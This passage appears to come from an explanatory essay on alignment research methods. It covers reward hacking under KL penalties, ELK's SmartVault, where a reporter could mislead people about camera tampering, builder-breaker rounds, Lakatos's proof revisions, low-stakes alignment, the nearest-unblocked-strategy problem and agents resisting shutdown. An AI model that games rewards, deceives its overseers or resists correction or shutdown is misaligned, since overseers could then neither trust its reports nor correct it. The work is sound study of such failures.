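Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed how a policy could earn high reward without producing better outputs, despite a penalty for diverging from the base policy. They treat the reward as the true value of an output plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, which roughly means that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can behave normally almost all the time and occasionally produce an output with an enormous error. Its average reward can then be as high as we like while its divergence from the base policy is as close to zero as we like, and its outputs are on average no better than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the penalty works, and relaxing it gradually brings large gains in true value.

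Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, the larger with seven billion parameters. The rewards for tens of thousands of sampled texts looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for texts with extreme rewards found none worth exploiting. This is mildly reassuring about those two models but is little evidence about later ones. They also doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

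Another of their results applies almost directly to quantilizers. They consider an agent that samples from the base policy but keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. This is quantilizing, and a higher threshold corresponds to a smaller q. When the error is independent of true value and its tail is heavy enough, raising the threshold eventually selects for error alone, and the average true value falls back to that of the base policy. Taylor's bound still holds, but the usefulness assumption fails.

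In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found a different weakness, which concerns base safety. The base policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, and a policy can stay close to that model without staying close to the people. Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the model gives it a tiny probability because it can't rule the action out. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

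The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that gives weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, favouring those with short descriptions. For each hypothesis there is another that fits the past equally well but predicts that people will start maximizing the agent's reward after some event that has never happened. If it takes Δ extra bits to describe the event and the reward-maximizing behaviour, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximize its reward while diverging from the imitator by no more than roughly Δ bits in total. With more training data, the simplest event that has never happened takes more bits to describe, but the increase is so slow that it hardly helps.

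Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned an agent with a KL penalty towards a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent exploited the probability that the model still assigns to simple behaviour, and they call the results bad but not catastrophic. They say that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly the way the theorem describes. The experiment does not test their claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple.

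Cohen and colleagues don't apply the theorem to quantilizers, but it has a clear consequence there. Suppose a designer studies people, finds that they take a dangerous action one time in a million, and builds γ by imitating them. If the imitator gives that action a probability of one in 10,000 in an unfamiliar situation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it with probability 1%. The designer's calculation was correct for human behavior, but the system's base distribution is the imitator's. They suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. This avoids the problem in theory, but the ideal version requires too much computation, and they had no way to test an approximation.

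The 2026 guarantee for Bengio and Richardson's predictor, C × R, has the same form as Taylor's bound. R, the initial share of dangerous predictors, corresponds to the base risk, and C, the most that training could multiply that share, corresponds to 1/q. But the selection is now among predictors during training, which happens far less often than an agent acts, so the single-use assumption is much more plausible. Base safety is just as hard to establish, because somebody has to show that R is small.

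## Attacking the proposal in builder-breaker rounds

Once a proposal's assumptions are written down, someone has to try to break them. Paul Christiano and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did this as an exchange between a builder and a breaker, though one person can play both roles. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the rules and applies them to a single problem, getting an AI system to report what it knows.

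### The rules

Each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which is a way the world could be in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder says what the trained system should do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad system that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder can dispute this story, usually by asking for more detail and looking for a contradiction.

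If the story falls apart, the breaker has to find another. If it holds up, the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker's story has to be plausible but not likely. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they feared that a strategy might work for AI systems about as capable as people but fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. They also thought this standard would make research faster, since researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. A strategy must also be competitive, so the breaker can win by showing that it needs far more computation than ordinary training.

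When the breaker can't defeat a vague idea, the builder makes it more specific, which gives the breaker more to attack. If a fully specified strategy still survives, the next step is to build it and run experiments.

A builder who runs out of ideas can go back to the breaker's stories and fill in the details, because a story that sounded plausible may turn out to be impossible. For example, it may require a computer to simulate every atom of a room that contains the computer itself, which no computer can do. If the stories still seem plausible, the builder can add an explicit assumption that rules them out, or look for what they have in common. Christiano and colleagues would count it as a result to find one test case that defeated every strategy they could think of and made them doubt that the problem had a solution.

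### The same loop in program synthesis

The builder is trying to establish a statement of the form

∃s ∀w ∈ W: Safe(s, w),

or "there is a scheme s that is safe in every plausible world w". Software engineers face a similar statement when they want a program that is correct on every input. They can't usually try every input on every possible program, so a technique called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis keeps a short list of inputs that have caused failures:

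1. Choose a candidate program.
2. Search for an input on which it fails, and stop if there is none.
3. Add that input to the list, find a program that works on the whole list, and go back to step 2.

Suppose we want a program that returns the larger of two numbers. "Return the first number" fails on (1, 2). "Return the second number" works on that pair but fails on (2, 1). "Compare the numbers and return the larger" works on both, and no other input breaks it.

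In alignment, the breaker searches in step 2 and the builder finds the new candidate in step 3. Because each scheme has to handle every earlier story on a growing list, people can make progress even while every scheme fails. But unlike a computer, which can often prove that no failing input exists, a breaker may find no failing world only because they didn't think of one. Nobody has an exact definition of W, so the players also have to argue about which worlds are plausible.

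### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and so many locks, motors and other devices that people need an AI system to operate it. The system's main part is a predictor, which uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video scores highest.

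Those actions might protect the diamond, but they might also replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good. The predictor could only have predicted that video correctly by taking the tampering into account, so information about the tampering is somewhere inside the predictor. The builder adds a reporter, another part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

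To win, the breaker must describe a reporter that understands the question and gives a clearly wrong answer even though the predictor has the right one. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake makes a good test case. If the thief instead replaced its carbon atoms one by one over many years, people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond was still there, so the reporter's answer wouldn't be clearly wrong.

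The builder starts by training the reporter on situations that people fully understand, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The builder hopes the reporter will also answer honestly in situations that people don't understand.

For the test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and anyone who knows some of the values can calculate probabilities for the others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

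The builder wants a *direct translator*, which finds the diamond in the predictor's net and converts its position into human terms. The breaker points out that training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video. Both give the right answer to every training question. If people mislabel even one example, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake. Once the vault is run with plans that people can't follow, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person into believing it.

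Real neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues reply that a network might still do some of its reasoning the way a Bayes net does, and that they see no reason why the messiness would make honesty easier to train.

### Richer training data

The builder's next idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer would therefore give the wrong answer in training.

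The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more careful observer, who checks for all 100 tricks. This reporter matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor has detected the trick. But it still fails if the AI system exploits something no person understands, such as an unknown fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory.

The builder could use AI assistants to teach people such facts. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and iterated amplification would produce honest assistants. Even then, the breaker can suppose that ordinary training finds some knowledge far more efficiently than any process people could follow. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why. People would then need much more computation to keep up with the predictor,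 so the strategy would not be competitive.

To avoid that problem, the builder might search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The breaker supposes that the best picture doesn't include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it would predict the video very well but would not know how to answer the question.

### Penalties on the reporter

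Better data hadn't separated the two reporters, so Christiano and colleagues turned to how each one works inside. They considered training that minimizes

L(r) + λP(r),

where L(r) measures the reporter's mistakes, P(r) is a penalty on some feature of its internal workings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same L, and training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The builder needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

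A complexity penalty may favor the translator over the human simulator when the predictor is small, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the simulator's description length, H bits, stays the same as the predictor grows. The translator's length, T(n) bits for a predictor with n variables, may eventually exceed H, and the penalty would then favor the simulator.

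A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about it. A translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed about what happened, while a human simulator has to reason through the human model again. The penalty fails if this reasoning is easy for every question in the training data, but they could not rule out that someone could design a dataset in which it is hard.

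The builder can also penalize reporters that wait for the predictor's final output. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond, whereas a human simulator seems to need the finished video. The breaker responds with a robber who rigs the camera to always show the diamond before deciding whether to steal it. People will then believe the diamond is safe whatever the robber decides, so a reporter can save time by answering "safe" immediately, before it is certain what the robber will do.

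The builder can also penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies, while a translator is fitted to one predictor. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. The check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as a few physical laws do even when they govern a vast number of atoms.

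Finally, people can compare the reporter's answers across situations. If two break-ins are nearly identical and the reporter mentions only the one that people could have noticed, something is wrong. The breaker supposes that a reporter could learn to give false answers that pass these checks more easily than it could translate. Christiano and colleagues called their own argument for this "very far from watertight".

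A narrower problem remained, called ontology identification. A model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. The task is to find out how the unfamiliar concepts of a model that predicts well correspond to ours. This leaves out predictors that develop learning processes or goals of their own, and Christiano and colleagues did not know whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty. Someone can work on it without believing in any of the strategies that led to it.

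### Paying for new counterexamples

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes to outsiders for taking the builder's role. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry won if it handled every published counterexample, so that breaking it would require a new assumption about the test case. ARC kept a list of the assumptions it had already used, such as that the predictor's model may be far larger than the human's. An entry had to work in a world where all of them were true, or show that some were impossible or contradicted each other.

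The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) prize. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, $274,000 in total. *ELK prize results* groups about 90% of the entries by the counterexamples that defeat them. ARC had already considered most of the approaches and was surprised by how similar the entries were.

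In one group of entries, whether a version won a prize or an honourable mention depended on whether ARC needed a new assumption to break it. These entries proposed rewarding the reporter when a second AI system could use its answers to do some other task, on the theory that true answers would be the most useful. The simplest versions fail because a reporter can hide a code in its choice of words. ARC thought this was nearly always possible, so it did not count this as a new assumption and gave these versions an honourable mention. Better versions stripped out the wording and checked the answers for consistency. These won prizes because, to break them, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide its code in details of the world that the camera doesn't reveal.

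Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter be continuous, meaning that its answers should change only slightly when the world changes only slightly. A robber might steal the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. In the first attempt the screen takes a second to go up, in the next half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the camera's video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so a direct translator describes them in almost the same way, but a human simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine attempts and says the diamond is safe in the tenth.

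To turn this into a penalty, the builder needs a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious one is the distance between the predictor's internal states, so the builder penalizes reporters whose answers differ greatly when those states are close. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores information as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly and be penalized. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother representation doesn't obviously help, because the world isn't always smooth either. A slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

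### Recording which claim died

A note that says "continuity: broken" would throw away most of what Marks contributed. After each round, it is better to write down the exact claim that the counterexample refuted, what the breaker had to assume, and what still holds:

| Builder's idea | Claim that died | What the breaker assumed | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on easy questions | Good answers to easy questions guarantee honest answers to hard ones | Truth and human belief agree throughout the training data | People can label easy cases reliably |
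| Let the operator label | Only an honest reporter can match the operator's labels | A reporter can simulate a very careful observer | Operators can label tricks that observers miss |
| Teach people with AI help | People can learn what the predictor knows at similar cost | Training finds some knowledge much more cheaply | AI help could increase the number of cases people can label |
| Penalize complexity | Translating is always simpler than simulating a person | The predictor's model is far larger than the human one | Translating may be simpler for small predictors |
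| Require continuity | Similar internal states always mean similar worlds | The predictor stores knowledge in a form like sentences | A human simulator's answers can jump when the truth hardly changes |

Most of these claims were refuted only as universal statements and could still hold in practice. If experiments showed that the internal states of real predictors vary smoothly with the world, Marks's penalty would be worth trying on them. A later reader can use the table to see which experiment to run.

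Sometimes the breaker finds a gap in the reasoning, where every stated assumption is true but the conclusion still doesn't follow. The record should then name the missing assumption, since the breaker hasn't refuted any claim.

### Does the game discard good ideas too early?

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski describes the exchange as a cooperative game in which both players map the same space of proposals and each is responsible for avoiding a different kind of error. The breaker should therefore look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. Demski also allows a version without the worst-case standard, in which the builder argues that a scheme will probably work and states the assumptions that make a counterexample unlikely.

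Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the game leads people to accept one speculative danger after another until they are searching "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was a network that first learns by imitation and then receives rewards for approaching a diamond. A breaker would say the network might come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds, and many people would conclude that simple reward training can't work. Turner suspected such a network would know little about the details of its own training at first, so the early rewards would attach to its concept of a diamond. He admitted he might be wrong, but he wanted people to ask what conditions would make the breaker's story true, and he thought that experiments on current networks could help answer this.

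Demski replied that the game is meant to work like a search, where a counterexample makes one branch look less promising without ruling it out. If the other branches turn out worse, the players return to it. The builder can also answer a counterexample by running an experiment. Turner partly accepted this and said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it. They still disagreed about how much experiments on today's networks can show about far more capable ones. Demski compared extrapolating this way to guessing what lies beyond the next hill by looking only at this side.

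ARC's prize rules show why Turner's worry is reasonable. Each entry had to survive every earlier assumption at once, and a counterexample, like a safety argument, becomes less likely with every assumption it needs. If it needs five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is about one in 400. The scheme still fails under the worst-case standard. Someone who would accept a 1% risk might keep it, unless many similar stories add up to a much larger risk, which Demski warns is often the case. Recording the breaker's assumptions lets readers with either standard use the same result.

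### Breaking many proposals

People get better at breaking proposals with practice. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, recommends playing the builder-breaker game five or ten times as much as one otherwise would. A newcomer might break five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two and break those along with more from the literature. Benson-Tilsen thinks beginners should attack complete proposals for safe and useful AI, because people who study only components don't learn to recognise shell games, presumably meaning proposals in which each part looks sound because the difficulty has moved to another part.

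He also advises generalising broadly from each failure. The breaker proposes a rule such as "no proposal can work unless it does X" and then tries to refute it, which reverses the usual roles. ARC had done something like this with the SmartVault. After its attempts to use richer data failed, it suspected that no improvement in data would be enough and that training would have to take account of the network's internal structure. It then named the most likely exception, a way to make the training objective too computationally difficult to cheat.

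Benson-Tilsen had worked on the problem for about ten years, but he acknowledges that he offers all this without evidence. The second half of his advice matters most, because a sweeping rule that nobody tries to refute would discard good ideas even faster than the game Turner complained about.

### AI systems as builders and breakers

AI systems are already useful breakers in mathematics, where a computer can check a counterexample. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes models trained to find counterexamples and prove them correct in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. On a validation set, they succeeded on the first attempt 49.8% of the time, compared with 25.4% for the best rival model. With nine attempts, the figures were 54.1% and 39.9%.

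People who check alignment counterexamples could borrow a rule from *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tested language models on randomly chosen mathematical conjectures. An AI reviewer had to classify each proposed counterexample as verified, invalid or inconclusive, and could not call one invalid just because the argument for it was flawed. Similarly, a breaker's story may describe a real failure even if it is badly told.

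The most impressive evidence about AI builders comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Teams of agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents trained small open models, received scores on several benchmarks and tried again. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

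Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

The researchers chose these problems partly because public benchmarks can measure success, and they named eliciting latent knowledge as an example of work that is much harder to supervise. In program synthesis terms, the agents did the builder's half of the loop, looking for a method that handled every failure on a fixed list. The length of the list mattered here too, since methods tuned on only one benchmark did not generalise. Another AI system acted something like a breaker by inventing new conversations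 to provoke the bad behaviour. The trained models usually did better than the originals but still misbehaved sometimes, so none of the methods would pass a worst-case standard. Another version of the study has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

It is harder to tell how well AI systems can criticise an argument like the one for the SmartVault. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) offers a way to measure part of this skill. It contains 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, philosophy and other subjects, with expert ratings of whether each critique is correct, how strong it is and whether it attacks a central point. Models typically did no better on it when they reasoned at length before answering.

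*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why mistakes in automated alignment research could go unnoticed. If developers train AI researchers to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, so an AI breaker could overlook the same flaws as an AI builder. This matters much less when the breaker finds a counterexample, because people can examine it without having to trust the breaker. When the breaker finds nothing, the only evidence people have is that it failed to find a counterexample.

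## Revising after a counterexample

After a breaker finds a counterexample, the builder has to decide how much of the proposal to change. Mathematicians face the same decision when someone finds an exception to a result they thought they had proved. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied one such case in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), which he wrote as a conversation between a teacher and pupils, with footnotes naming real mathematicians who had made the same arguments.

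### A formula and its proof

A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in the numbers of vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F):

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler thought the formula held for every polyhedron. The teacher offers a proof that comes from Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. For a cube, this leaves 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
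2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. The cube now has 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and adding back the missing face gives 2.

One pupil objects that if we remove a triangle from the middle of the cube's network, we lose a face but no edges or vertices. So step 3 is false as stated, although the cube still satisfies the formula. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a step of the proof, whereas a global counterexample refutes the conclusion.

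A cube with a cubic hollow inside is a global counterexample. It has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A square picture frame with diagonal joints at its corners is another, because its total is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

The teacher answers the local counterexample by changing step 3 so that he removes only triangles on the boundary of the network. A pupil shows that this can still fail if the order of removal splits the network in two, so the teacher claims only that a suitable order exists. He could instead have kept the original step and limited the formula to polyhedra for which that step holds, but it would then have covered only the tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.

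The earlier guardrail argument has a similar weak step, the claim that its predictor is accurate. Suppose the predictor greatly overestimates the harm of watering a plant. The claim is then false, but the guardrail only blocks a harmless action, and the agent still rarely does serious harm. The builder can replace the claim with a weaker one, that the predictor rarely underestimates serious harm, and the argument still works.

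A local counterexample is more worrying in alignment than in geometry. Euler had checked his formula on many solids, so he had reason to believe it without a proof. Nobody has a comparable record of running superhuman systems safely, so until someone repairs the argument, there may be little reason to believe its conclusion.

### Giving up, or changing the definitions

After the hollow cube appears, one pupil wants to abandon both the formula and the proof. The teacher agrees that the formula is false as stated but keeps the proof, because it splits one claim into three that people can examine separately. Abandoning human feedback because it cannot guarantee safety repeats the pupil's mistake, since people's comparisons still carry information about what they want.

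Another pupil, Delta, rejects the hollow cube instead. He says a polyhedron is a surface, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other, and each satisfies the formula. The class then joins two tetrahedra at a vertex, which gives 7 − 12 + 8 = 3. Delta adds a rule that there must be a path between any two faces that doesn't pass through a vertex. When the picture frame appears, he adds a rule about cross-sections.

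Lakatos calls redefining a term to exclude a counterexample "monster-barring". Each redefinition preserves the claim that all polyhedra satisfy the formula V − E + F = 2, but the claim covers fewer solids. A pupil in his dialogue sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, which would end the dispute and leave nothing to investigate. Real mathematicians came close to this. Lakatos cites Ludwig Schläfli, who refused to count a star-shaped solid as a genuine polyhedron because it didn't satisfy the formula.

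In alignment, the words most open to being redefined to escape a counterexample are "aligned", "honest" and "what people want". Suppose a designer claims that training on human ratings produces a system that does what people want, and a critic points to encryption software that raters liked but that doesn't protect data. If the designer replies that what people want is whatever they rate highly, no counterexample is possible, and the claim no longer gives anyone a reason to use the software.

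Some new definitions that rescue a claim from a counterexample are worth having. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that Euler's formula for polyhedra picked out an important class of solids, roughly those that can be deformed into a sphere. It disputes Lakatos's view that his own method produces such changes in concepts. A good test of a new definition is whether people can use it without mentioning the claim it rescued. "Never says what it believes to be false" passes this test as a definition of honesty, because people can ask whether a system meets it without knowing how the system was trained.

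### Restricting the claim

A pupil called Beta admits that the hollow cube and the frame are polyhedra and limits the formula to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. Lakatos calls this exception-barring. It is more honest than changing the definition, but Beta cannot know that his list of exceptions is complete. If we put a small cube in the middle of a larger cube's top face, the result has no cavity or tunnel, but its vertices minus edges plus faces equal 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 instead of 2.

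Beta also tries restricting the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This excludes all the counterexamples above, but also many polyhedra that satisfy the formula. For example, pushing one vertex of a polyhedron inwards can make it non-convex without changing the number of vertices, edges or faces. Convexity can still be a sensible place to start. A mathematician might prove the formula for convex polyhedra, notice that the proof never uses convexity, and then look for the condition it does use.

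Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* openly restricts its claim by assuming that people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This rules out AI systems that could corrupt their training or seize control before people can correct them.

This sets aside most of the difficulty of distributional shift, the difference between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters later. When conditions change, the system may behave badly for a while, but developers retrain it on the new situations before its mistakes do much damage. They don't have to anticipate the one situation in which it would do something irreversible. The main remaining problem is finding a good objective to train on.

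Christiano makes this precise. Let Uₜ(y) be the total value we expect if the system gives output y at step t and an aligned system makes every later decision. Call the system's real output yₜ and the aligned system's output yₜ*. Since Uₜ(yₜ) already assumes aligned decisions from step t + 1 onwards, it equals Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*). The total loss, compared with using an aligned system throughout, is therefore the sum of the losses from single decisions:

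Σ [Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)].

Suppose that no single decision can change the total value by more than ρ, and that retraining takes k steps. The goal is to keep the loss over T decisions to roughly

ρ × k × √T.

Ignoring a constant factor, if ρ is 1 and k is 100, the bound is 100,000 over a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the bound per decision falls to 0.01. But if one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would be so large that the bound would guarantee nothing.

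If the objective is perfect and the training problem is convex (roughly, it has no false optima), standard results guarantee a bound of this kind. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano argues only informally that neural networks should do about as well.

He preferred this restriction to working on outer alignment in general, because the vaguer term made it easy to hide difficulties. For example, he might have assumed that a system with a good objective would generalise correctly from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't, when he considers getting that generalisation right a core part of the problem. Separating the low-stakes part also lets researchers make progress without dealing with everything at once, and if they get stuck, the problem they are stuck on is easier than the full one.

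The restricted problem is still worth solving. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every large change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people don't understand the steps, the world can still deteriorate without any single decision being a disaster.

One commenter later concluded that existing techniques had mostly solved the low-stakes problem, and noted that many accounts of AI risk now rely on deceptive systems that change the world abruptly. I think the first claim is premature, because people still can't reliably judge work they don't understand, even when each decision matters little. The second is a fair warning that much of the danger may lie in the excluded cases.

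A restriction is most useful when its author says what fails outside it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) does this for an argument that a system trained through debate is safe to deploy. The argument assumes low stakes. Without that assumption, developers can no longer rely on retraining to correct the system, so they also can't claim that its error rate will stay the same throughout deployment. The system might behave well in training and differently afterwards. According to the paper, the restricted argument still has uses, such as for early AGI systems that do alignment research under careful conditions.

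### Adding the assumption that failed

The teacher's own method is to find the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and make that step a condition of the formula. Step 1 fails for the picture frame, because we can't stretch it flat after cutting out a face, and it also fails for the hollow cube. The teacher limits the formula to polyhedra that pass step 1, which he calls "simple". Lakatos calls this method lemma-incorporation (a lemma is a smaller claim that a proof relies on).

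The small cube on top of a larger one passes step 1 but fails step 2. The large cube's top face is now a ring around the small cube, and one line from the ring's inner border to its outer one doesn't cut the ring in two. The step needs only that every diagonal cut its face in two. Requiring triangular faces, as Beta expects the teacher to do, would exclude the ordinary cube. With both conditions, the formula covers ordinary cubes and many dented solids that the restriction to convex polyhedra excludes.

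The revised theorem still leaves out some solids for which the formula is true. If the front and back of the picture frame are each a single ring-shaped face, the total is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The frame breaks steps 1 and 2, but the two errors cancel. Lakatos has a pupil complain that each new condition makes the theorem more certain but reduces what it covers. The remedy is to look for a deeper proof that needs fewer conditions.

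The new condition has to come from the proof. One pupil presents a cylinder as a polyhedron with three faces, two edges and no vertices, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 instead of 2. Another points out that a rule requiring at least 17 edges would exclude the cylinder. That rule would also exclude the cube, and no step of the proof requires 17 edges.

In alignment, Kwa and colleagues' analysis of the penalty for moving away from a base model supplies such a condition, which is that errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true value. The restricted claim is much weaker than "the penalty prevents reward hacking", but it gives researchers something to measure in a real reward model. A condition such as "the system does not exploit the reward" would also have excluded their counterexample, but only by assuming the conclusion.

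### Patches that keep failing

Builders often respond to a counterexample by forbidding the bad behaviour it describes. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system which searches for the highest-scoring option will then tend to choose something very similar that the rule doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, from a website that explained alignment concepts, illustrates this with an imaginary system that maximizes human happiness:

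1. The system plans to give people heroin, so its programmers penalize that.
2. It switches to cocaine, and they penalize a list of known drugs.
3. It starts planning to invent a new drug, and they penalize forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug.
4. It plans to build a separate machine to give people heroin, and they extend the penalty to machines in general.
5. It plans to pay people to do it, and they penalize all involuntary use of such drugs.
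6. It plans an advertising campaign for heroin, and they penalize persuading people to take drugs.

The system then goes back to helpful work and seems safe. Later it becomes capable enough to prevent further changes to its goal, and finds that it can alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

The harmful plans resemble one another because the features that gave the first plan a high score are still available after the programmers block it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* notes that changing the reward has much the same problem as adding a constraint. Beta's list of exceptions was also incomplete, but unlike a polyhedron, a system that maximizes its score searches for gaps in the list.

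According to Arbital, this can happen only when the system is searching for high-scoring options, there are too many options for people to check, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. In noughts and crosses, designers can forbid the centre square and check every other square. Chess has far too many positions to check, but a program can recognise checkmate exactly, so its designers don't need an endless list of bad ways to win.

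Arbital's *Patch resistance* names the wider problem. A difficulty is patch-resistant if most simple fixes make it reappear somewhere else. This can happen because an action, such as avoiding shutdown, helps with almost any goal, or because what people value is too complicated for a short description. A patch-resistant difficulty may still be solvable. AI researchers once kept adding special rules to logic so that a program could infer a burglary from an alarm, but not if it also knew of an earthquake. Bayes nets later handled such cases without those rules, because they represent how causes and effects are related.

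Christiano doubted that anyone would build a system that maximizes a goal minus a list of penalties, because the design "looks totally doomed". He read the argument mainly as a reason to reject designs with explicit goals. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would also turn out to maximize something once someone described them in detail. The heroin story is a thought experiment and cannot settle this, but it does suggest that after two or three similar patches, a builder should stop patching and look for the assumption behind all of them.

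The assumption here is that the designers can list every bad way to raise the score. Adding it as a condition makes the claim true but narrow, so that it covers noughts and crosses but not the care of human happiness. Arbital suggests limiting the system to kinds of action that people have approved, instead of allowing everything they haven't forbidden.

### Choosing a response

| Response | What it costs in content | Sign of misuse |
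|---|---|---|
| Give up the proposal | Everything, including steps that the counterexample didn't touch | Nobody can say which step failed |
| Redefine the terms | The cases that the words no longer cover | The new definition has no use except to save the claim |
| List the exceptions | Each case on the list | The list grows with every counterexample, and the new cases resemble the old ones |
| Retreat to a safe domain | Many cases where the claim was true | People quote the result without its restriction |
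| Add the failed assumption as a condition | Cases that break the condition but would have turned out well | The argument never uses the condition, or the condition restates the conclusion |
| Replace a failed step with a weaker one | Nothing, if the conclusion still follows | Nobody checks whether the conclusion still follows |

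## Turning a failed scheme into an open problem

Before outsiders can work on what is left of a failed proposal, they need a problem statement. It should give:

- the setting, meaning the kind of system and the choices open to it
- what a solver may take as given
- a success condition that someone else can check
- the known counterexamples, as test cases
- the difficulties that the statement assumes away
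- the reason a solution would help with the larger aim

The shutdown problem has most of these parts, and it grew out of the failure of one particular scheme.

### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Developers may want to switch off an AI agent whose goal turns out to be wrong. But an agent that maximizes almost any goal will achieve less of it if they do, so it has a reason to stop them. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested a method called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for whatever it would lose so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown.

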